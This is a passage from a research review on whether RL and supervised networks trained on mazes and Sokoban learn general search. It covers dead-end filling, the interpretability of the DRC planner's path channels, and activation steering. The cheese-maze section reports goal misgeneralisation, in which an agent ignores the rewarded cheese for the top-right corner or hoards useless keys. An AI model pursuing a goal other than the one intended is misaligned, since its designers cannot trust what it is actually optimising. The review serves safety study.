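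The theory takes the abstraction as given and doesn't explain how an agent would learn it. The formula above also assumes that the agent has learned accurately about every abstract state it visited, and that all patterns of visits are equally likely in training and in testing. Only the starting positions change between training and testing, while the rules, rewards and observations stay the same. The result is therefore about extrapolation and doesn't directly cover mazes with loops or boxes that the agent can pull.

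This is a theoretical result, not an experiment on trained planners. To illustrate it, the researchers computed a lookup table of how often each action was best after every recent history of a given length. The table covered starting positions within three steps of the goal, and they tested it at distances such as 10, 50 and 100 steps. At 50 steps, remembering the last four steps worked much better than remembering one or two. Memories longer than four steps did worse, because the agent kept meeting histories that weren't in the table and had to move at random. A neural network could treat a new history like a similar familiar one, so the table probably exaggerates how much longer memories hurt performance.

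Mustakim and Lehnert go further and suggest that a small set of abstract states is necessary for generalising to more complex tasks. An upper bound on the loss can't establish this, because it can't show that the loss must be large without such a set.

For Sokoban, the biggest gap in the theory is that it leaves out the computation needed to work out which abstract state the agent is in. A small abstraction is useful only if the network can do this with little computation. Hot and cold requires only a short memory. We could also sort all Sokoban positions into four groups by the best next move, but putting a position in the right group might require solving the level.

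### Training on small problems, testing on large ones

Trained networks provide some evidence that a good representation can carry over to much larger state spaces. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) trained graph neural networks on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones.

A graph neural network represents a problem as a set of objects and the relations between them, such as block A being on block B. It keeps a list of numbers for each object and updates that list using the lists of related objects. The update rule is the same for every object, so the network can process a problem with any number of objects. The networks here ran 30 rounds of updates, then scored the states the agent could reach in one move. The researchers therefore supplied both a symbolic description of the problem and one step of lookahead.

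The researchers trained the network with actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part chooses moves and another estimates how many steps remain. Each update used one sampled move in the standard version and every available move in the all-moves version. The table gives the share of test problems solved when the agent always took the most likely move that didn't return it to an earlier state.

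| Domain | Largest training problems | Largest test problems | Solved, standard | Solved, all-moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, one tower | 7 blocks | 17 blocks | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks, several towers | 7 blocks | 20 blocks | 100% | 100% |
| Visitall (visit squares) | about 3×3 | 10×10 | 100% | 100% |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 8 floors, 5 passengers | 59 floors, 29 passengers | 97% | 100% |
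| Delivery | fewer states | more states | 96% | 100% |
| Gripper (carry balls) | 9 balls | 50 balls | 80% | 100% |
| Spanner (tighten nuts) | 4 nuts, 6 spanners | 12 nuts, 24 spanners | 82% | 68% |
| Logistics | fewer states | more states | 77% | 36% |
| Grid (keys and doors) | fewer states | more states | 71% | 79% |
| Reward (collect rewards) | 10×10 | 25×25 | 40% | 80% |

Gripper suggests that the number of states may matter little. Nine balls can be divided between two rooms in 512 ways, and 50 balls in more than $10^{15}$. The all-moves network learned from problems of up to nine balls and solved every test problem, presumably because the same carrying routine works for any number of balls. However, nobody looked inside these networks for plans, so they may have generalised without planning.

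Ståhlberg and colleagues blame most of the failures on representation and complexity. In Logistics, the agent moves packages by truck and plane. It needs to know whether the vehicle carrying a package is already in the destination city, and this kind of graph network can't work that out because it involves relating too many objects at once. Adding this fact to the input raised the success rate of the all-moves version from 36% to 91%. In Reward, the agent sometimes couldn't find its way to the nearest reward because the reward was more squares away than 30 rounds of updates could cover.

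The other difficulty is that training rewards the shortest solution. Finding it is NP-hard in Logistics and Grid, so a compact policy that always does so is unlikely to exist, although simple policies can solve every problem with longer solutions. The researchers changed the Logistics objective to maximising the chance of reaching the goal without looping. With this change and the extra input, the network solved all the Logistics problems, and its solutions were 11% longer than the shortest where the two could be compared.

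Their diagnosis fits Logistics well, but they didn't demonstrate a full repair for Grid or Reward. Spanner is an exception, because the network could in principle represent what it needed. The researchers suspected that training hadn't included enough unsolvable positions. When they calculated the value of each policy exactly, the trained policy solved every test problem. A good representation is therefore not always enough, and the network also has to be trained on the right cases.

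### How network size has to grow

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) examines which problems a single network can solve at every size, given a good representation. It studies networks that represent objects and relations, including graph networks and transformers. It measures a network's size by its depth, the number of layers, and its breadth, the largest group of objects for which the network stores joint information. Memory and computation grow quickly with breadth. With 50 objects, a network of breadth 2 handles 2,500 ordered pairs, and one of breadth 3 handles 125,000 triples.

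Their analysis works backwards from the goal. Suppose block A is on block B and the agent has to clear B. It must first clear A, then free its hand while keeping A clear, and finally lift A off. The width $k$ of a problem is, roughly, the number of earlier achievements that the planner must protect while it works on the next one. In this example $k = 1$. If the shortest solution has $T$ steps and each relation involves at most $\beta$ objects, there is a network that solves the problem with

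$$\text{breadth } (k+1)\beta \quad \text{and depth proportional to } T$$

For clearing a block, the breadth is $(1+1) \times 2 = 4$, however many blocks there are. The depth can still be large, because solutions may become very long. But if a simple rule picks the right subgoals without a search, the depth grows only with the number of levels of subgoals, which may be about the logarithm of the solution length $T$. For example, a solution of 1,024 steps has ten levels if every goal splits into two subgoals.

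Mao and colleagues found that Gripper needs only constant breadth and depth. Blocks World, Logistics and two other standard domains also need constant breadth, but their depth grows with the size of the problem. Sokoban has no constant breadth, even when the goal is a single condition, and it has no simple rule for choosing subgoals. The researchers link this to limited free space, since a push that helps one box can use up room that another needs, and the planner may have to protect more and more conditions at once. They conclude that a network of fixed size probably can't solve Sokoban in general.

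They also trained networks on problems with about ten objects and tested them on larger ones. In a simple version of Logistics, a network with three layers solved all problems with 10 cities, 30% with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network whose number of layers grew with the number of cities solved every problem at all three sizes. In Blocks World, networks of fixed and growing depth both succeeded every time, but with 50 blocks the fixed-depth network took 15.7 steps on average and the growing-depth network took 3.5.

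Networks can avoid some of these limits by applying the same layer repeatedly or by learning shortcuts. According to Mao and colleagues, these methods are enough to solve Blocks World and to find a path through any maze without loops. An alternative explanation for why maze networks might learn narrow methods is therefore that mazes without loops have a structure that permits shortcuts, whatever their size. Sokoban seems to lack such a structure, so Garriga-Alonso could be right that it demands a different kind of planning, even if the number of states isn't the reason.

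These theorems all describe networks that would be large enough, but they don't show that training would find those networks or that no smaller network would work.

### Where the views predict different results

Success on new levels of the same kind is consistent with all three views, so the useful experiments change one feature of training and then measure transfer to a new structure or goal.

| Change in training | Memory argument | Heuristics view | Abstraction view |
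|---|---|---|---|
| More boxes, with the same board size and number of levels | Better transfer | Worse transfer | Little change if the same representation still works |
| More computation per move | No clear prediction | More search, so better transfer | Better only where the answer needs longer chains of reasoning |
| Objects and relations as input instead of a grid | No clear prediction | Better heuristics, mainly for familiar kinds of level | Much better transfer if the relations also hold in the new puzzles |

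Adding boxes distinguishes the two views most clearly, provided the networks learn the training levels about equally well. Otherwise, the four-box network might transfer badly simply because it had learned less than the one-box network.

Small randomised mazes would also help. The memory argument predicts that networks will learn narrow methods in them, while *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* describes them as one of the likelier places for search to emerge. Researchers could train one network on mazes without loops and another on mazes of the same size with loops, then give both a new goal. A large difference in transfer would favour an explanation based on maze structure, since the number of states would be the same.

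The abstraction view is harder to refute, because someone could explain almost any result afterwards by proposing a suitable abstraction. To test it properly, researchers would have to say in advance which features the network needs to represent and predict where it will fail without them. Adding the missing fact to Logistics came close to such a test.

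## Mazes: planners that can hold every state

If Garriga-Alonso's argument is right, planning learned in mazes will be narrow, because a network can hold every state of a maze at once. However, the most thoroughly tested maze networks learned from labelled solutions, not by reinforcement learning. They were trained to turn a picture of a maze into a picture of the correct route. They output the whole route at once, without taking actions or receiving rewards.

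These networks show which methods training produces when memory is plentiful, but not whether reward alone leads to planning. Garriga-Alonso's maze network was of this kind, so his comparison between mazes and Sokoban changes both the training method and the number of states.

### Running the same layers for longer

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13×13. Each network repeated a block of four convolutional layers, using the same weights each time. The number of repetitions is easy to change after training, so the researchers could give the networks more computation on larger mazes. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the labelled route exactly.

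Recurrent networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% with five extra repetitions at test time. Ordinary networks, which have separate weights in every layer, did worse at every depth compared. With 44 layers, for example, they solved 22.5% of the larger mazes, while recurrent networks of the same depth solved 29.7%.

Too many repetitions made the answers worse again. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this problem "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it:

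- Recall: the network receives a fresh copy of the maze picture on every repetition. Errors that build up in the activations can then no longer wipe out the problem itself.
- Progressive training: the network runs for a random number of repetitions, and training then treats the result as a new starting point from which to reach the solution. A network trained like this can't rely on behaviour specific to, say, the fifth repetition. It has to learn steps that improve any partial solution.

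With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average. With recall alone they solved 83%, and without recall they failed. The researchers also ran the network for 2,000 repetitions on each of 100 mazes measuring 201×201. It solved 74 and got only one pixel wrong in 20 of the other 26.

After the network had run 50 repetitions on one maze, they also replaced its activations with those from a different maze, and it still solved the original maze. It also recovered when they set all its activations to zero. It had evidently learned a procedure that works from almost any starting activations.

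This is impressive extrapolation, but the networks had enough memory at every maze size. A 9×9 maze of this kind is a 5×5 grid of cells joined by 24 passages, so it has 49 open squares. A 201×201 maze has 20,401, which means about 400 times as many states. But the number of activations also grew with the size of the image. The network had 128 per pixel, and each maze square covered about four pixels, so it had over 500 activations per square at any maze size.

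### Dead-end filling

Garriga-Alonso found that a network built to Bansal and colleagues' design solved mazes by dead-end filling. This method treats any open square with walls on three sides as a wall, unless it is the start or the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the small example below, S marks the start, G marks the goal, dots mark open squares, and a solid wall surrounds the maze.

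```
    a b c d e
1   S . . # .
2   # # . # .
3   . . . . .
4   . # # # .
5   . . . # G
```

1. Squares e1 and c5 each have walls on three sides, so the rule fills them in.
2. This turns e2 and b5 into dead ends, and the rule fills those too.
3. Over the next four rounds it fills a5, a4, a3 and b3, one per round.

After six rounds, nine open squares remain: S, b1, c1, c2, c3, d3, e3, e4 and G. These are exactly the route.

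Opening the wall at c4 creates a loop that leaves the route at c3, runs round the lower left of the maze and returns to c3. The loop doesn't help in reaching the goal, but every square on it has at least two open neighbours, so none ever becomes a dead end. The rule fills e1 and e2 and then stops, leaving 16 open squares, seven of which are not on the route.

Opening d5 instead gives two routes to the goal, one of 8 moves and one of 12. Dead-end filling leaves both open because it doesn't measure their length.

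The rule only needs to look at a square's immediate neighbours, so a convolutional network can apply it everywhere at once, in a maze of any size. The number of rounds needed equals the length of the longest dead-end branch. This would explain why the networks needed more repetitions on larger mazes, and why they extrapolated so well when given them. Dead-end filling produces a plan, but it isn't search under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition because it doesn't compare possible futures. Success on a 201×201 maze is therefore not evidence of search.

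It is more general in another respect, because it works for any start and goal. In Wentworth's terms, it is retargetable, at least within mazes, but the structure of the maze limits it.

### Changing more than the size of the maze

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested how far two trained networks matched this rule. DT-Net was Bansal and colleagues' best maze network. PI-Net was an implicit network, which searches for a set of activations that another repetition would leave unchanged. Both had trained on the same 50,000 mazes, each 9×9. None had loops, and the start was always a dead end, with exactly one open neighbour.

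Besides making the test mazes larger, the researchers let the start be anywhere, so that it could have several open neighbours. They also added loops by opening each remaining wall between two cells with probability $p$. The last column of the table shows what an exact dead-end-filling program would do.

| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net | Exact dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9, as in training | 100% solved | 100% solved | Solves all |
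| Larger, up to 99×99 | 100% | Near 100% for smaller mazes, lower above 59×59 | Solves all |
| 9×9, start anywhere | 72% | 94% | Solves all |
| Loops added | Falls steeply as $p$ rises | Falls steeply as $p$ rises | Fails if there is any loop |

More repetitions didn't help with the loops. This is what we would expect from dead-end filling, which has nothing left to do once the dead ends are gone. A 9×9 maze has 16 walls that could be opened, and each one creates a loop, so the proportion of mazes that exact dead-end filling would solve is

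$$(1-p)^{16}$$

That is 85% for $p = 0.01$, but only 19% for $p = 0.1$ and 3% for $p = 0.2$.

Knutson and colleagues then compared the networks' outputs with those of a dead-end-filling program on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and values of $p$. DT-Net's output matched the program's 98.8% of the time. On mazes without loops this means little, because any good solver will find the only correct route. The mazes with loops are much more informative, because the network and the program made the same mistakes on them, leaving the same useless squares in the answer. PI-Net's outputs matched the program's exactly much less often, because they usually looked like those of dead-end filling with pieces of the path missing.

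Even DT-Net had not learned the rule exactly, as it failed on more than a quarter of the mazes with unrestricted starts. Side branches next to the start still end in dead ends in these mazes, so the rule should fill them as usual. Accuracy fell as the start had more open neighbours, while maze size made little difference. Many of the mistakes were in the start square or right next to it. This is likely because the network's version of the rule depends on the start having one way out, which was always true in training.

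Matching outputs also don't prove that the network goes through the same steps as the program. It is also hard to tell from the activations when the network has finished. When Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for over 3,000 repetitions, its activations usually kept alternating between two patterns, as they did for 98 of 100 mazes at 59×59. Bansal and colleagues had thought that their networks settled into one fixed pattern. The alternation had no visible effect on accuracy.

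### Training on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that included loops. They used the DT-Net design, a simpler implicit network called IT-Net and, for comparison, an ordinary 30-layer network. They generated 100,000 mazes for each value of $p$, kept a tenth back for validation, and tested the trained networks on mazes that varied in size and number of loops.

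Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.01 sharply increased overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net, even though only about 15% of 9×9 mazes contain a loop at that setting and about 1% contain more than one. But as $p$ rose, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their outputs stopped resembling any algorithm the researchers could identify.

Knutson's (2025) Colorado School of Mines thesis, *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, reports that adding loops to relatively few training mazes dramatically improves "overall generalization", but that more varied training does not improve extrapolation.

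The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Overall accuracy in the paper is an average over all the test mazes, most of which resemble the training mazes with loops more than those without. A network that used to fail on nearly every maze with a loop can therefore raise its average a lot while doing worse on large mazes. The thesis describes the same kinds of networks, the same failure on loops and the same remedy, so its "overall generalization" is probably a similar average. In this report's terms, the extra variety helped the networks handle structural change but made them worse at extrapolation.

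The thesis and the paper differ more in how they interpret the jump. Knutson takes it as a sign that the network has switched to emulating a different algorithm. The paper says this is possible, but that the emulation is only approximate and it's hard to say with confidence that any of the retrained networks behave algorithmically. The paper's more cautious reading seems better supported, because a network that had learned a correct method for mazes with loops, such as breadth-first search, should have solved larger mazes when given enough repetitions.

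Larger mazes in these tests also have more loops, which may explain some of the networks' trouble with them. A 59×59 maze has 841 walls that could be opened, so at $p = 0.01$ it has about eight loops on average, while the training mazes at that setting rarely have more than one.

These experiments are close to one suggested earlier, which keeps the maze size fixed and changes only the loops. Opening a wall adds one square to a maze of 49, so the networks trained with and without loops faced almost the same number of states and had the same memory for them. They still learned noticeably different methods, which the structure of the training mazes can explain but the number of states can't.

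When trained only on mazes without loops, IT-Net solved mazes with loops better than the other networks did. This is another reason to doubt that ample memory leads to dead-end filling in particular. Networks trained on the same mazes can learn methods that work on a wider or narrower range of mazes, depending on the networks' design and training.

These experiments don't show that small mazes can produce general search. Garriga-Alonso's prediction that small mazes lead to narrow methods fits DT-Net well, and the retrained networks were narrow in a different way. The experiments cast more doubt on his explanation than on his prediction. The networks were also never given a new task, such as visiting every square, which would be the hardest kind of test.

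### An agent trained to find cheese

The best-known maze agent trained by reinforcement learning is a mouse that looks for cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a modified maze game from Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. The agent sees a picture of the maze and earns a reward when it reaches the cheese. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere, but the researchers always put it in the top right corner during training.

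When the researchers then placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the top right corner. In training, going to the cheese and going to the top right had earned exactly the same reward. The agent could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, so its ability to navigate had generalised. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

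The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a larger region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. As with the loops, the kind of variety mattered. The agents had seen a huge range of maze layouts, but varying the layout didn't weaken the association between the cheese and the corner.

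Another of their experiments used mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned the agent a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless and fetching them delayed the reward.

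An agent that compared plans by the reward they would earn would not do this. But the result doesn't rule out planning, because an agent could plan competently to collect keys. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it.

### Inside the cheese-seeking agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the activations of one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. This is the work by Turner and his collaborators that Filan raised with Garriga-Alonso. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, and it isn't recurrent, so it chooses each move from the current image alone. Langosco and colleagues had trained it on 100,000 mazes with the cheese in the top right 5×5 squares. The mazes fit on a 25×25 grid and have no loops.

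Mini and colleagues looked at 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split, so the agent had to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, whereas the agent trained with the cheese in a fixed location had ignored it.

A simple statistical model using only three distances predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close to the point where the routes split. Straight-line distance helped predict its choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the route. If the agent were comparing the two routes by length, straight-line distance should make no further difference. The agent seems instead to be attracted to nearby cheese, which fits Turner's view of the network as a set of competing impulses.

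About halfway through the network, the researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels mark where the cheese is. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the activations with ones recorded in other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

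They could even redirect the agent by changing a single number. This layer has 32,768 activations, over 50 for every square of the maze grid, and setting one of them to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The method had limits:

- Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target.
- Editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than editing one. In 13×13 mazes, a measure of how likely the agent was to follow the path to the target rose from 0.647 to 0.695.
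- Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track it.

The researchers also recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference while the agent was running made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They did the same for the top right corner, where adding the difference strengthened the agent's tendency to go there and subtracting it had no effect. If the network stored its current goal in a single place, we would expect both adding and subtracting to work. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on the situation and represents them redundantly.

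The experiments show that the agent represents where it is heading and that this representation affects its behaviour. A plan in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense also includes the moves in between. Mini and colleagues did not look for activations that predict future moves, and they did not find the agent generating and comparing several routes. The agent must have some way of telling which branch leads to its target, since a purely local rule would often take the wrong turn. It might work out a whole route internally, or it might use its 15 layers to do something closer to dead-end filling.

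Redirecting the agent shows that at least some of its navigation works for more than one destination. This is a limited form of the retargetability that Wentworth describes, and it appeared in a network with ample capacity to represent every state. But the redirection never worked perfectly, and all the mazes were like those used in training.

Those mazes had no loops, so the agent never had to choose between a short and a long route to the same square. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the task with a fixed maze size and randomly placed blocks, which can leave several routes to the cheese. A better test of whether navigation depends on the absence of loops would be to redirect an agent in mazes like these and check whether it takes the shorter route to its new target.

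## Sokoban: what a network learned when states outnumber its activations

A four-box Sokoban level has far more states than the DRC has activations, so the DRC directly tests what a network learns when it can't store every state. Researchers have worked out much of how the DRC solves these levels. Its method can do several things that dead-end filling can't, but boxes and targets are built into it throughout.

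### How the network works

Most of the results below come from a version called DRC(3,3), which has three layers that run three times per move. For each move, it does the following:

1. An encoder turns the picture of the level into 32 numbers per square.
2. Three recurrent layers process these numbers in turn. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number per square. The new number at a square depends on the 3×3 block of squares around it and on what the layer stored earlier.
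3. The three layers repeat this twice more, and the last layer's output feeds back into the first each time.
4. A final stage reads the whole board, chooses a move and estimates future reward.

Information mostly travels one square per layer, although each pass also receives a summary of the whole board. About 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million weights are in the final stage, which leaves less than half a million for building the plan.

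Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) on Boxoban for two billion steps. It solved 99.3% of new ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, and it solved 97.3% of new ordinary levels.

### Thinking steps and pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, close to the gain Guez and colleagues had reported. The extra time mostly prevented hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it got its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them, which often blocked the way for another box. The gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps, and the agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more.

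Bush and colleagues designed levels to show how the agent used the extra time. Each level has one box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor, so the agent has to move that box aside first. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and recorded how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them.

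| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

For every four extra squares of corridor, the agent needed about one more thinking step to avoid the mistake, as if something had to travel along the corridor first. A search looking further ahead could produce this pattern, but the arrow-marking rule described earlier would too.

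The agent also sometimes gains time on its own by pacing in a small loop, touching no boxes and returning to where it started. A four-step loop lowers its score by 0.4 points, so pacing raises the expected score if it increases the chance of solving the level by more than about four percentage points.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these loops in medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five moves. Several experiments suggest that the agent paces because it needs the time:

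- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path afterwards for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- The agent's plan was less accurate than usual when a loop began, and it improved faster during loops than at other times.
- The researchers trained versions of the agent that could stand still at a lower cost than moving. These agents stood still more as the cost fell, but the total time they spent in loops or standing still hardly changed.

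Training therefore produced an agent that delays irreversible moves while its plan is poor. This behaviour is good evidence that computation between moves matters, but it doesn't show what the network is computing.

### Reading and changing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict future box moves. On hard levels, its F1 score was 86.4%. F1 combines missed predictions and false alarms into one number, and 100% is perfect. The probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. A similar probe for the agent's own movements scored 72.3%.

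To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. They edited the activations at individual squares by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted. Along the short route, they added the weights for "never", and at the box's starting square, they added the weights for the first direction of the long route.

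After edits to the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% after random edits of similar size. In levels where the agent itself could walk a short or a long route, the figures were 98.8% and 27.8%. The probes also showed that the agent's later plan changed to fit the new route.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a similar test on difficult levels that nobody had designed for the purpose. If $h$ is the list of activations at a square and $p$ is the probe's weights for a direction such as "up", their edit was

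$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for "up" to at least $\alpha$. The change made a box go in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The failures seemed to come mainly from pushes that would have left a box stuck, which the agent avoided despite the change. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. The network therefore seems to have some mechanism that can override its plan to prevent bad pushes.

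The two papers appear to disagree about how often edits to the agent's planned walking route work. They worked almost every time for Bush and colleagues, but at most 20.7% of the time on the other paper's difficult levels. A likely explanation is that the planned route matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues used levels where the agent chose between a long and a short walk, while the difficult levels mixed walking with pushing.

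### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how the network constructs these plans. They classified 59 of its 96 channels as path channels, which mark future moves. The plan can be read directly from these channels, without a probe.

The network builds it by applying a few local rules at every square, many times over:

1. Start: filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent switch on short path segments next to them. The segments lead away from boxes and towards targets.
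2. Extend: other filters lengthen each segment by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so a path tends to keep its direction until something blocks it.
3. Stop: walls, targets and boxes add negative activation, which cancels the extension where the path should end.
4. Prune: when a segment runs into an obstacle, negative activation spreads back along it through the same filters that extended it. The failed segment fades and another can grow in its place.
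5. Choose: when two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

These five steps overlap, and all of them can happen at once in different parts of the board. Several paths can also grow at the same time.

The researchers followed the pruning step in a 20×20 level. A path growing backwards from the target reached a fork where it could go straight or turn. It went straight because straight extensions are stronger, then turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative activation at the wall spread back towards the fork and weakened this branch, while the other branch grew until it met the path from the box. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network kept the bad branch and tried to join the two paths through the wall.

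They also tested this on 512 levels, in cases where a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. Making that square's activation positive prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in channels for moves far in the future, but only 48.9% in channels for moves coming soon. The second rate is probably lower because negative activation also has other uses in those channels, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding stuck boxes.

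To turn a complete box path into a series of moves, the network copies it into the agent's channels and shifts it by one square, because the agent stands behind the box it is pushing. These channels then add the agent's walking route to the box, and a few other channels select the next move.

### How well the evidence supports this account

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels carried over from one move to the next. The network could still recompute their activations from the current picture, but it couldn't build on earlier work, and it solved 57.6% fewer medium-difficulty levels. Erasing the same information from the 37 other channels reduced the number solved by 10.5%, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the path channels matter much more, and not only because there are more of them.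 Without the path channels' carried-over information, the network still solved over two-fifths of the levels it normally solves, presumably because it can rebuild enough of a plan within a single move in the easier ones.

They also edited the channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action. The table includes the best results from the 2024 probes for comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
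|---|---|
| Next-move channels covering the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels alone | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels alone | 53.2% |
| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The first two rows provide little evidence about planning, since those channels hold only the next move. The box path channels matter more here, and editing them works slightly better than using the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also pick up channels that correlate with the plan without affecting the agent's behaviour.

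These findings come from one trained network, so the researchers looked for the same structure in four others that started from different random weights. An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels and six to eight agent channels in each. All four had filters that extend paths in both directions. The mutual suppression between directions also appeared, though the researchers describe the pattern as characteristic of "most" of the networks. This structural comparison makes it unlikely that the mechanism was a fluke of one training run. The researchers did not repeat the editing experiments, so it is less certain that every part works the same way in all five networks.

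The timing during training is also consistent with this. In the main network, the mutual suppression was in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of training, and most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million. Bush and colleagues saved copies of their own agent throughout its first 50 million training steps and found that those with more readable plans also gained more from thinking.

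To save walking, the network sometimes switches from one box to another partway through a plan, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain what determines when it switches. Small changes that should make no difference, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan the network selects.

### A plan without a list of states

Because the network stores directions at individual squares, it can plan without a separate entry for each arrangement of the boxes. The 59 path channels hold 5,900 numbers on a 10×10 board, however many states the level has. This is an inference from the mechanism Taufeeque and colleagues describe, as they weren't testing the memory argument.

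A result from the 2024 paper supports it. Taufeeque and colleagues solved the same levels with A*, a standard algorithm that explores states one by one, starting with those that seem likely to lead to a short solution. If the DRC worked similarly, it should need more thinking steps for levels where A* explores more states. They found little sign of this, though the DRC might estimate very differently which states look promising.

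The compression leaves out where the other boxes will be when the push at a given square happens. The network makes up for some of this by using separate channels for roughly the next 10 moves and for moves about 10 to 50 steps away. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the short-term channels hold the earlier push and the long-term channels hold the later one. After the first push, the second direction moves into the short-term channels.

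Even so, boxes can interfere with each other. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. Bush and colleagues found levels where the agent first planned the same mistake, then corrected it by sending one box elsewhere. An algorithm that tracked whole arrangements would recognise every such conflict. The DRC seems to detect some of them, and nobody has explained exactly how.

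This counts against the last step of Garriga-Alonso's argument. The state space was too large to store, but that didn't require the network to develop a general search procedure. It learned a compact way of describing plans that suits Sokoban. This is closest to the abstraction view.

The network's method is still more general than dead-end filling. The DRC can grow two routes around an obstacle and then choose one, and it can abandon a route that has failed. Its extension filters reflect what happens to a box when the agent pushes it, so they contain part of a model of the game's rules, even though nobody supplied one. It can also plan for several boxes at once, including pushes that must happen at different times.

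These abilities might have nothing to do with the number of states, because the Sokoban and maze studies also differ in the consequences of mistakes, the number of objects to coordinate and the training method. If a DRC trained on one-box levels learned the same five steps, the size of the state space would be very unlikely to explain them.

Much of the method is also specific to Sokoban. Paths start at boxes and targets because the first filters respond to how these look. The filters that extend paths rely on a box moving one square in the direction of the push, and the protection against stuck boxes presumably relies on the agent being unable to pull. There is no obvious way to specify a different goal. If the task were to keep boxes away from the targets, the same filters would probably still draw paths towards them. Bush and colleagues redirected a box, but its destination was still a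 target, so their result doesn't show that the planner can take on new goals.

Bush and colleagues call what the agent learned a "domain-specific planning algorithm". They point out that searching from both ends suits Sokoban unusually well, because it is obvious where to begin in each direction. In many other problems, it isn't clear which final states to work backwards from.

### Is it search?

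Researchers disagree about whether this method counts as search. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that it doesn't. They found signs of plans changing, but they didn't find a separate value for each plan or any sign that the network held several plans at once and compared them. A probe could reproduce the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but they suspected the probe was just counting the squares the agent was going to step on. They also said the rest of their evidence was compatible with search.

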